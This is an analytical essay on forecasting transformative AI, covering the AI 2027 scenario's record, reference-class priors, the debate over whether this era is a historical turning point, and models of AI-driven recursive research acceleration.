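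The worst shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, yet the forecasters had scored it at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score mostly reflected a mistake about the starting point. They now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for April 2025, which made it look as if there had been almost no progress in between. Kokotajlo said the speedup had grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point.

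This defence is reasonable, but the forecasters still extrapolated from a wrong estimate of the current value of their most important number, which nobody can observe directly.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. They had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new range is not strictly comparable with the old one. They also recorded misses on politics and security. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled insiders, but neither prediction had come true. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was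 earning around $65 billion.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic that, by November, AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. The team had overestimated this speed-up in 2025 and then badly underestimated it in 2026.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Many others revised their forecasts that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel's forecasters had earlier disagreed widely, with five giving medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, apparently for the same milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

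These reversals are not independent. Mowshowitz describes them as responses to the METR report, which had also prompted the *AI 2027* team's revision. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the new dates will be wrong too.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising their views too quickly. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings on the pace of AI research at one company, but became less comfortable with the conclusions others drew from them. Sceptics mostly doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold it back. METR's report has no evidence on that step.

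### Do forecasts of use err the other way?

Forecasts that AI would soon take over a whole job have mostly been too fast. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. In 2020 the project's successor, Waymo, still offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix, according to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2012 that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. The number of doctors grew instead, as did the number of American radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2016.

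The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that people consistently underestimate the time between a demonstration and wide adoption. For example, a German team's van drove itself for 20 km along a public motorway in 1987, but thirty years later the first cars with nobody inside were only just appearing on public roads. At New Year 2018, Brooks published dated predictions running to 2050 so that people could hold him to them, and he has graded them every January since.

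Brooks's best example of delay, from outside AI, is IPv6, a new system of internet addresses. Engineers had defined it by 1996 because the old addresses were running out. There was no technical barrier to adopting it, but by the end of 2017 it carried only between 2% and about 20% of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010.

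Brooks predicted that a restricted driverless taxi service would first open in a major American city no earlier than 2022, and that broader services would operate in ten such cities no earlier than 2025. In June 2022 Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, at night and in good weather, which is close to the restricted service he had described. Waymo had opened a driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, so whether his first prediction was right depends on whether those suburbs count as a major city. At the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in five metropolitan areas.

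Brooks was far closer than Urmson, but the form of his predictions helped him. A forecast of "no earlier than 2022" fails only if the event comes early, so he would have scored just as well on it if driverless taxis had never arrived.

Some forecasts of AI use have been too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, Lifland and Kokotajlo report, overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 (88%, against an actual 81%) but predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the share was 5.7%. They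 were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now.

Forecasts about the uses of AI have therefore been too slow in some cases and too fast in others. Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would pay for software that helps with work they already do, but expected machines to do whole jobs alone too soon, especially where this required new equipment, permits and insurance. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen plants and carbon capture, which also need expensive equipment, were too fast as well.

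### How much can a few years of underestimates prove?

Expert forecasts made in 2022 and 2024 were too slow, which refutes the claim that AI always arrives later than people say. Anyone who applied that rule at the time would have made worse forecasts than the experts did.

The missed forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they have common causes. Larger models and better training in step-by-step reasoning raised scores on MATH, FrontierMath and the Olympiad. Someone who failed to foresee those advances would have been wrong about all three tests, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three.

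Past underestimates also do not mean that today's forecasts are too slow, because forecasters learn from their errors, as Todd did by the end of 2025, and can overcorrect. The dates published in November 2026 already reflect the faster progress, so adjusting for it again would count the same evidence twice.

Forecasts decades ahead are even harder to judge from a short record. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The participants who had been most accurate over three years were no more likely to agree about the long run than the others.

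The price of computing fell as Moravec expected, but his forecast still misled because he used that price as a proxy for intelligence, which he could not measure. Today's forecasters improve on this by measuring what AI does, though mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They still have to assume that progress on those tasks will carry over to the rest of human work.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It would be a greater surprise than the Olympiad gold medal was. Both groups expect that he won't have done so, so that outcome would do little to show which group forecasts better.

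## Is it improbable that we live at a turning point in history?

Some people reject forecasts of transformative AI without considering AI itself. They reason that humanity has lived through thousands of centuries, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the decisive one.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), made this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to cause a revolution greater than any before it. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wants commentators to assume the same about time. He accepts that a period can be special, but thinks anyone who claims this about their own period needs "extraordinary evidence".

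Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000. A person who lives to 100 is therefore alive for 100 of those 300,000 years, which he gives as 0.33%. The correct figure is 0.033%, or one in 3,000, so his error makes the share ten times too large and weakens his own case. If humanity lasts a million years in all, the share falls to 0.01%.

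He adds that people naturally overrate their own time, because they experience everything from inside it. He also thinks the great period of technological change is over. Electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight all came between about 1830 and 1970, and he considers them far more important to human life than the iPhone.

### What should we count?

DeBoer's list of people who ignore the principle included Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the calculation treats all years alike, although nobody thinks a new doomsday weapon was as likely to appear between 184,500 BC and 184,400 BC as in the twentieth century.

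Asteroids are equally likely to strike in any year, so deBoer's calculation gives the right chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a particular lifetime. Great playwrights are more likely to appear when more people are alive. Inventions depend on the amount of technical and economic activity, so Alexander would use economic growth to look for turning points in technology.

The answer depends heavily on whether we count years or people. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people have been born, and that nearly 7% of them were alive in 2022. DeBoer cites the same percentage to show how few of us are alive now, but it is about 200 times the share he gets by counting years.

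| What is counted | Share belonging to one present-day lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years of human existence | 0.033% |
| People ever born | 7% |
| Productivity growth, in proportional terms | 15% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | 20% |
| Productivity growth, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Growth in world output, in absolute terms | 66% |

The last four rows are Alexander's rough estimates for deBoer's life so far, a little over forty years. World output rose in that time from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two-thirds of the increase since the Stone Age came in his lifetime. Alexander thinks this overstates recent progress. A tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds slightly more grain than an agricultural revolution that raises it from 10 to 100, but nobody would call the tractor the bigger advance. He therefore prefers to measure proportional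 growth, in which every doubling counts the same.

Even that figure depends on the economy's assumed starting size. A tripling of output makes up 20% of all proportional growth only if the economy started at about $500 billion a year. If it started with five million early farmers, each living on the equivalent of $1,000 a year, the share is 11%.

Alexander settles on a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale that AI forecasters expect, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles this to get roughly a 30% chance of another in one lifetime. The estimate is based on only two events and assumes that the coming decades will bring roughly as much growth as the past four, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Still, growth is a more sensible unit than years, because new technology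 and a larger economy, rather than the mere passing of time, plainly had something to do with the Industrial Revolution.

### Could people in the 1860s have said the same?

DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that, by Alexander's logic, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think they lived in extraordinary times.

People in the 1810s who thought they were living at a turning point would have been right, because the Industrial Revolution was under way. DeBoer, following the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, says that daily life changed far more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since. Yet someone in 1870 who applied his principle that living at a turning point is improbable would have put the chance of living through such a century at around one in 3,000, so the principle would have failed in the period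 he considers exceptional.

His objection is stronger against the claim that we live at the most important time in history than against the claim that we live at a turning point. Only one period can be the most important, so most people who believe theirs is must be wrong. But history can have several turning points, and transformative AI would only have to be one more.

DeBoer also imagines moving one American from 1910 to 1960 and another from 1960 to 2010. The first would find indoor plumbing, electric light, refrigerators and cars in most homes, while the second would find better versions of things most homes already had. Infant deaths fell from about 15% of births to 2.6% over the first fifty years, and to 0.6% over the second. DeBoer calls the later improvement very small by comparison, which is true when measured in lives saved per hundred births. Proportionally, the two periods look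 much more alike, because the death rate fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the first and to about a quarter in the second.

DeBoer argues that if progress has already slowed, it may slow further. This is a fair reply to people who expect smooth exponential growth for ever, but it does little to support his original figure. Alexander included the productivity numbers because they show the slowdown, and they lowered his own estimate only from 20% to 15%.

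### How unusual is this century already?

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), took the objection more seriously than Alexander did, since it had once been his main reason for doubt. He was defending a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century ever. If humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years and will last as long again, this is one of between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is one of tens of millions.

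Karnofsky replied that several facts make this century unusual, even leaving AI aside. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. It can keep growing at the present rate for no more than about 80 more centuries before reaching physical limits. And if humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the earliest people who will ever live, at a time when much is still undecided.

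Karnofsky supposed a 10% chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives each century a one in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens. This is far above one in tens of millions, but more than a hundred times lower than the probability he was defending. He accepted that closing the gap would require specific evidence about AI.

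He also described a way to set a starting probability from the history of AI research alone. It builds on an old puzzle about how someone who knows nothing of astronomy, but has seen the sun rise every day so far, should estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Under the classic solution, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).

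If each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives about an 18% chance of success between 2022 and 2036. That is too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky then helped to run, adapted the method in a report that measured attempts by researchers' time and computing power as well as by years. The report's best guesses for the chance of artificial general intelligence were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 (with a range of 5–35% for 2100).

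These probabilities are much higher than deBoer's because they concern a narrower question. People have been trying to build intelligent machines for about seventy years, not 300,000. Seventy years of failure would be strong evidence against success next week but only weak evidence against success in the next seventy years, especially since most of the money and computing power spent on the problem was spent recently.

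### The most influential people who will ever live

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) gives the lowest starting probabilities in this debate, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* His title borrows a phrase from Derek Parfit, who believed that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. MacAskill defined a time as influential to the extent that someone living then can do good by spending a given amount of resources directly, instead of investing it for later. He then asked whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

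If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a person picked at random is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. MacAskill also thought the claim that we live at a turning point was "fishy", meaning that there is a ready alternative explanation for why it seems true. Just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it, someone who concludes that they live at the decisive moment should suspect their own reasoning. MacAskill's example is Li Si, an adviser to the Qin ruler in the third century BC, who urged him to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin did unify China, but their dynasty then lasted only fifteen years.

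The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a problem with how MacAskill used the size of the future. MacAskill assumed that humanity will survive and spread, but many people consider this a critical time because humanity might not survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. The expected number of future people can still be astronomical, but in one case out of ten we have no successors who could be more influential than we are. The right starting probability is the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, which depends mostly on the short futures. MacAskill's figure is closer to 1 divided by the average N, which is much smaller because long futures raise the average population so much.

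On Mogensen's assumptions, the chance that a given person alive today is among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. That chance is low mainly because 7.7 billion people are alive. The same assumptions give at least a 10% chance that our generation is the most influential from now on.

MacAskill also argued that influence grows with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, so any money that person wanted to spend on the distant future would have done more good if we had spent it instead. Our descendants will probably know more than we do, and could use our money better. This argument matters for MacAskill's question, which was when philanthropists should spend, but it has little bearing on whether AI will transform the economy in the 2030s, since that could happen even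 if people in 2300 were better placed to do good.

He conceded that rapid growth is the best reason to think the present is unusual. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10 billion billion economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like today's can therefore last only a small part of history. A civilisation that is inventing things quickly is also more likely to come across a decisive invention.

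MacAskill has since become less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Since writing his sceptical piece, he had informally compared people who reasoned from broad historical patterns with people who reasoned from the details of a case. He found that the second group had done better on the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He regretted not having kept a formal record, and without one it is hard to know how many of that group's failures he has forgotten. He also noted that most superforecasters do not share his new views.

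### How much evidence would be enough?

Strong evidence can raise a low starting probability very quickly. Alexander gives the example of a baby who had a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles but can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor and multiply the starting odds by it to get the new odds.

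Raising deBoer's probability of one in 3,000 to even odds takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 3,000. MacAskill calculated that raising a probability of one in 100 million to just 10% takes a factor of around 10 million. For comparison, he put the factor from a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance at about 3, and noted that statisticians regard 100 as decisive.

The more reasonable starting points require much less evidence. Alexander's 30%, spread evenly over an eighty-year life, comes to about 4% a decade. Open Philanthropy's 8% over fifteen years comes to about 5% a decade. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, although both depend on considerable judgement. From 5%, a factor of 19 is enough for even odds, and three independent results as strong as that medical trial would provide that. A forecast for a single year starts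 at around 0.5% and needs a factor of about 200.

The evidence must also be of a kind that seldom appears when no turning point is coming. In an earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill listed periods that must have seemed decisive to people living through them, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. He supposed, conservatively, that only one century in a hundred had falsely given people that impression, which would limit the Bayes factor to 100. At the time, he thought there was a 0.1% to 1% chance that this was the most influential century, and called the numbers "very made-up".

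For technology, false alarms are surely more common than that. If one ordinary decade in five produces rapid progress and confident insiders, then seeing both again multiplies the odds of a turning point by at most 5, which raises a starting probability of 5% to at most about 21%. The excitement of the 1860s and the 1910s helps show how often people feel this way and what follows. Getting from 21% to even odds requires multiplying the odds by about four again, based on evidence that ordinary booms do not produce, such as machines that carry out research with little human help.

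## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

An insurer that knows only a new driver's age can estimate how likely that driver is to crash from how often other drivers of that age crash. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, and the share of them who crashed is the forecast. The driver may also live in the country, work nights and own a fast car, and each of these facts suggests another reference class with a different crash rate. An insurer with millions of past customers can look for people who match the driver in all these ways.

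AI is a heavily promoted product, a tool for almost every industry, a goal that scientists have pursued for seventy years and, if its builders are right, a change as large as the invention of farming. Nothing else fits all of those descriptions, so forecasters have to choose among broader classes of past cases or combine them.

### Hype, electricity and steady growth

People who bring up Moon bases and supersonic airliners are placing AI among the technologies that enthusiasts oversold. Karnofsky illustrates this reasoning with start-ups. Very few become anything like Google, even when their founders expect it, so we should doubt the next founder who predicts it. Start-ups are easy to count, but nobody has made a fair count of heavily promoted technologies, so the comparison with them is a reason for caution about AI but doesn't give us a percentage.

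AI's history contains fewer false alarms about human-level AI than people often suppose. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was more about "expert systems", programs that companies could sell for narrow tasks, so it probably shouldn't be counted as a second failed prediction of human-level AI.

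Ferguson (2026) thinks past hype cycles show that today's technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits, but *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* also accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision. Economists tend to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which many industries adopt and build on. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920.

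Computers were slow to affect the economy too. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman that *Time* magazine made the computer its machine of the year in 1982. Computers had little visible effect on productivity until the 1990s, when productivity growth more than doubled to about 3% a year. If AI follows this pattern, we should expect a delay of a decade or more and then one or two extra percentage points of growth for some years.

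Many people who work on AI think superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving, although electricity and the internet took decades to do so (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Factories were slow to electrify partly because people had to redesign them. The comparison with electricity is weaker if AI can do much of the redesigning itself.

A wider reference class is the whole modern record of the American economy, in which income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the growth rate for long. Judging by this record, AI is more likely to keep growth at 2%, by replacing the gains from older inventions as they run out, than to raise it much.

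Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a similar conclusion. According to Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, their central forecast was that AI might lift trend growth in US output per person to 2.1% for ten years. In the summary of a talk, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu (2025) contrasted economists who expect 2% growth more or less indefinitely with AI researchers who expect Dyson spheres soon, which are hypothetical structures that would surround a star to collect its energy.

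Much faster growth has happened in countries catching up. The Bennett School of Public Policy compares Anthropic's most extreme scenario, 15.4% a year, with the growth that turned China from a poor farming society into a high-technology economy in about 25 years. China's average was closer to 10%, but even that shows companies, consumers and officials can cope for decades with growth several times faster than 2%. China could grow so quickly because it adopted machines and methods that other countries had already invented. The richest economies have nobody to copy, so they could repeat China's growth only if something began to supply new inventions at a similar rate.

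### How long do ambitious research goals take?

None of these classes provides an estimate of when AI will be able to do everything people can. Davidson (2021) used the history of research to make one. His Open Philanthropy report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gave an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

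Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule does the same, but Davidson replaced its 50% chance in the first year with a figure based on past cases. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is 1 in (N + n).

Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N, with N = 300. The 64 failed years up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(N + 79), or 4.2%. The table applies the same formula to the classes Davidson considered.

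| Class of past cases | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, lowest plausible figure | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| The same, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6.4% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 7.7% |
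| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 8.9% |

Davidson thought the goals of scientific fields were the most relevant class. He listed eleven that researchers had achieved, in a median of 75 years, but the list left out fields that failed. He therefore conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, or 1 in 300 in the first year. Mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving one was much like building AGI.

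The last row of the table tests the method. Scientists are always working on several technologies that could change the world, and a method that predicted many such breakthroughs every decade would be wrong.

The result also depends on when the attempts began. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, as someone could argue, the 4.2% falls to 0.2%. This calculation treats all years alike, as deBoer did. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the figure rose to 3.1%.

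Davidson then measured attempts by effort instead of time. Counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as an attempt gave about 8%, because the field was growing faster than most. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used for training gave about 13%. He averaged these two results with the 4% from calendar years, giving each equal weight, and got about 8%. The choice of measure alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about three.

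Some of his assumptions now look dated. One version of the computing estimate assumed that the most expensive training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, and another assumed $100 billion. OpenAI spent more than the lower figure training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. On the other hand, six of the sixteen years have passed without AGI, which leaves a 2.6% chance by 2036 in the calendar-year version.

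The method's most serious limitation is that it ignores what AI can do. It would give the same answer today whether the best systems could barely finish a sentence or could solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Davidson acknowledged this and thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, the omission is more likely to make them too low.

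### One question, several answers

The choice of reference class greatly changes the answer to the 2022 tournament's question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100.

World output has not come close to growing by 15% in any of the past 150 years. If AI added a percentage point or two to growth, as computers did, growth would still be far below that level. A forecaster who relies on the modern economic record should therefore give 15% growth a probability near zero.

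The other obvious class contains the shifts to farming and to industry. If such changes were spread evenly, two in roughly 12,000 years would imply just over a 1% chance of another between 2022 and 2100. Davidson assumed instead that they become more likely when technology is advancing quickly, which gave a chance of about 1 in 130 a year at the present pace, or about 45% over the same period.

This 45% is a high estimate for the tournament's question. World growth is now around 3% a year, so it would have to increase fivefold to reach 15%. Industrialisation increased growth more than fivefold, but took over a century. Another change of that size could begin before 2100 without raising growth to 15% in time.

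A forecaster can average the figures from the two classes, weighting each by how much AI seems to resemble its members. With 10% of the weight on the great shifts and 90% on the modern record, the result is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 0%, or 4.5%. With equal weights, it is 22.5%.

A weight of 11% on the great shifts would produce the superforecasters' first median of 5%, and a weight of 6% would produce their final 2.5%. The AI experts' 25% would require a weight of 56%. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows that two people can agree on every historical fact and still make forecasts that differ tenfold.

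A reference class deserves more weight when it predicts events better than its rivals. When Davidson combined his estimates, for example, he reduced the weight of any that had implied AGI would probably exist by 2020. A year of ordinary economic growth is much less informative, because the modern record predicts one every time and the class of great shifts predicts one 129 times out of 130. Ten more ordinary years would lower a weight of 56% on the great shifts only to 54%, which would give neither side much reason to change its mind.

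### Why did debate not bring the two sides together?

One possible explanation for the tournament's result is that participants had dozens of questions to answer and too little time to consider each other's arguments. The organisers tested this in the spring of 2023 by bringing together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. According to Asterisk, participants each spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months, and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge.

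This second study was about the danger AI poses to humanity, so it is only indirect evidence about economic growth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the study's sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For them, at least part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause one.

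An essay in Asterisk argues that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to move far from the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience almost none of which relates directly to AI. The essay's author, who is sceptical of a sudden break in history, took part in a 2023 debate on explosive growth and finds that both sides are still making the same arguments.

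Economic models have not helped much, because readers can accept the mathematics and choose the assumptions that match what they already believed. Asterisk describes a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including inventing new ideas. Growth passes 20% and keeps accelerating under some assumptions, but stays ordinary under others.

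People can respond to evidence in the same way and still end up further apart. Suppose the superforecasters at 2.5% and the experts at 25% both saw a result that was three times as likely if explosive growth was coming as if it wasn't. Tripling the odds would take the superforecasters to about 7% and the experts to 50%. The difference between them would grow from 22.5 percentage points to about 43, although neither group had reasoned badly.

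Coey (2026) gives a more specific explanation in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Economists expect weak links, the tasks that are still slow or costly, to limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. A paper by Jones and Tonetti suggests that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. If Coey is right, better measurements of those tasks could narrow the disagreement. Asterisk could be right too, because how long people expect weak links to last may depend on their experience.

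Strong new evidence seems to change minds. Up to 80 hours of argument had failed to bring the two camps together, but several groups of forecasters revised their dates because of METR's November estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic. That estimate concerned AI's abilities, not economic growth.

### Are historical comparisons too reassuring?

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts the habit of looking for precedents. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who are uncertain about the present tend to choose a story whose ending they can live with. They compare AI with the nuclear arms race, which governments managed to contain, or with the Manhattan Project, and say less about Hiroshima. He thinks they risk underestimating how new the situation is.

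How people choose their comparisons matters, because anyone who picks a precedent for its happy ending is selecting it by the outcome they are supposed to predict. Believers in transformative AI can do this too, for example by choosing the Industrial Revolution because it eventually made most people much richer.

History still offers some guidance. One reader replied to Tooze that events can be new and still be explicable. A forecaster who says that AI is unlike anything before has no past cases to check a forecast against, and cannot use history to explain why growth should reach 30% a year rather than 3% or 300%.

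Tooze's argument shows how a comparison can be useful even when it fails. He thinks borrowed money and the pursuit of private fortunes drive the AI race, unlike the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's observation that stopping the AI boom might cause a huge stock market crash, whereas winding down the bomb project would not have. AI differs in the same way from von Braun's Mars plan, which needed the support of a single government. AI companies have many investors who would lose money if development stopped, but who can also withdraw their money if they lose confidence.

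## Does automating invention make AI different from earlier technologies?

People who expect transformative AI respond to all of these comparisons by arguing that aircraft, power stations and electric motors left invention to people, whereas an AI that can do research could help build a better AI, which could do more research. If that is right, AI could drive its own progress, and technologies that could not do this would be a poor guide to how it will develop.

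The best-known version of the argument comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called an ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His forecast that someone would probably build one before 2000 failed, but his reasoning about what would happen next does not depend on the date.

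Good was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he guessed that for twice the cost engineers could build an ultraintelligent one, which could then design its own successors.

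Good (1962) had already described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to advance faster than it ever had, and his guess for the date was 1978. He also considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling, in which case people would have machines that were extremely useful for finding information and that transformed research, but that lacked the inspiration of gifted humans. He bet against this outcome, but it is a fair description of what computers did for science over the next half-century.

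I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned this. Even if a machine could improve its own design, each improvement might be harder than the last.

Holden Karnofsky's version requires a less capable machine. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he proposed the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA would do everything people now do to advance science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of them, with some writing papers, some checking for errors and others managing the work. The systems would not have to be cleverer than human scientists, because developers could copy them and run the copies at high speed. The number of researchers could then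 grow as fast as people could make chips and improve software.

Faster aircraft did not automate aircraft design. The 707 shortened engineers' trips to meetings, but people still had to do design work such as working out the shape of a wing. To build a faster plane, Boeing needed engineers, wind tunnels, new materials and money.

### How research can feed on its own results

In his summary of *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky wrote that standard growth models imply an "economic singularity" if any technology fully automates innovation. Whether they do depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Economists often describe research with this equation:

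dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- **A** is the level of the technology. For AI software, it can be the amount of research that a system does with a given amount of computing power.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **δ** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **λ** describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
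- **φ** describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as A rises, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

In aircraft design, R does not depend on A. If φ is below 1, a company's percentage gains will shrink unless it keeps hiring more engineers.

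Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

dA/dt = constant · A^(λ+φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If the sum is 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

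Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When φ is below 1, λ + φ is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the quality of the software, which then more than doubles the research.

The table shows two cases. Both assume that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months.

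| Doubling | Time taken if r = 0.8 | Time taken if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 3rd | 17.0 months | 9.5 months |
| 5th | 24.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 7th | 33.9 months | 6.0 months |
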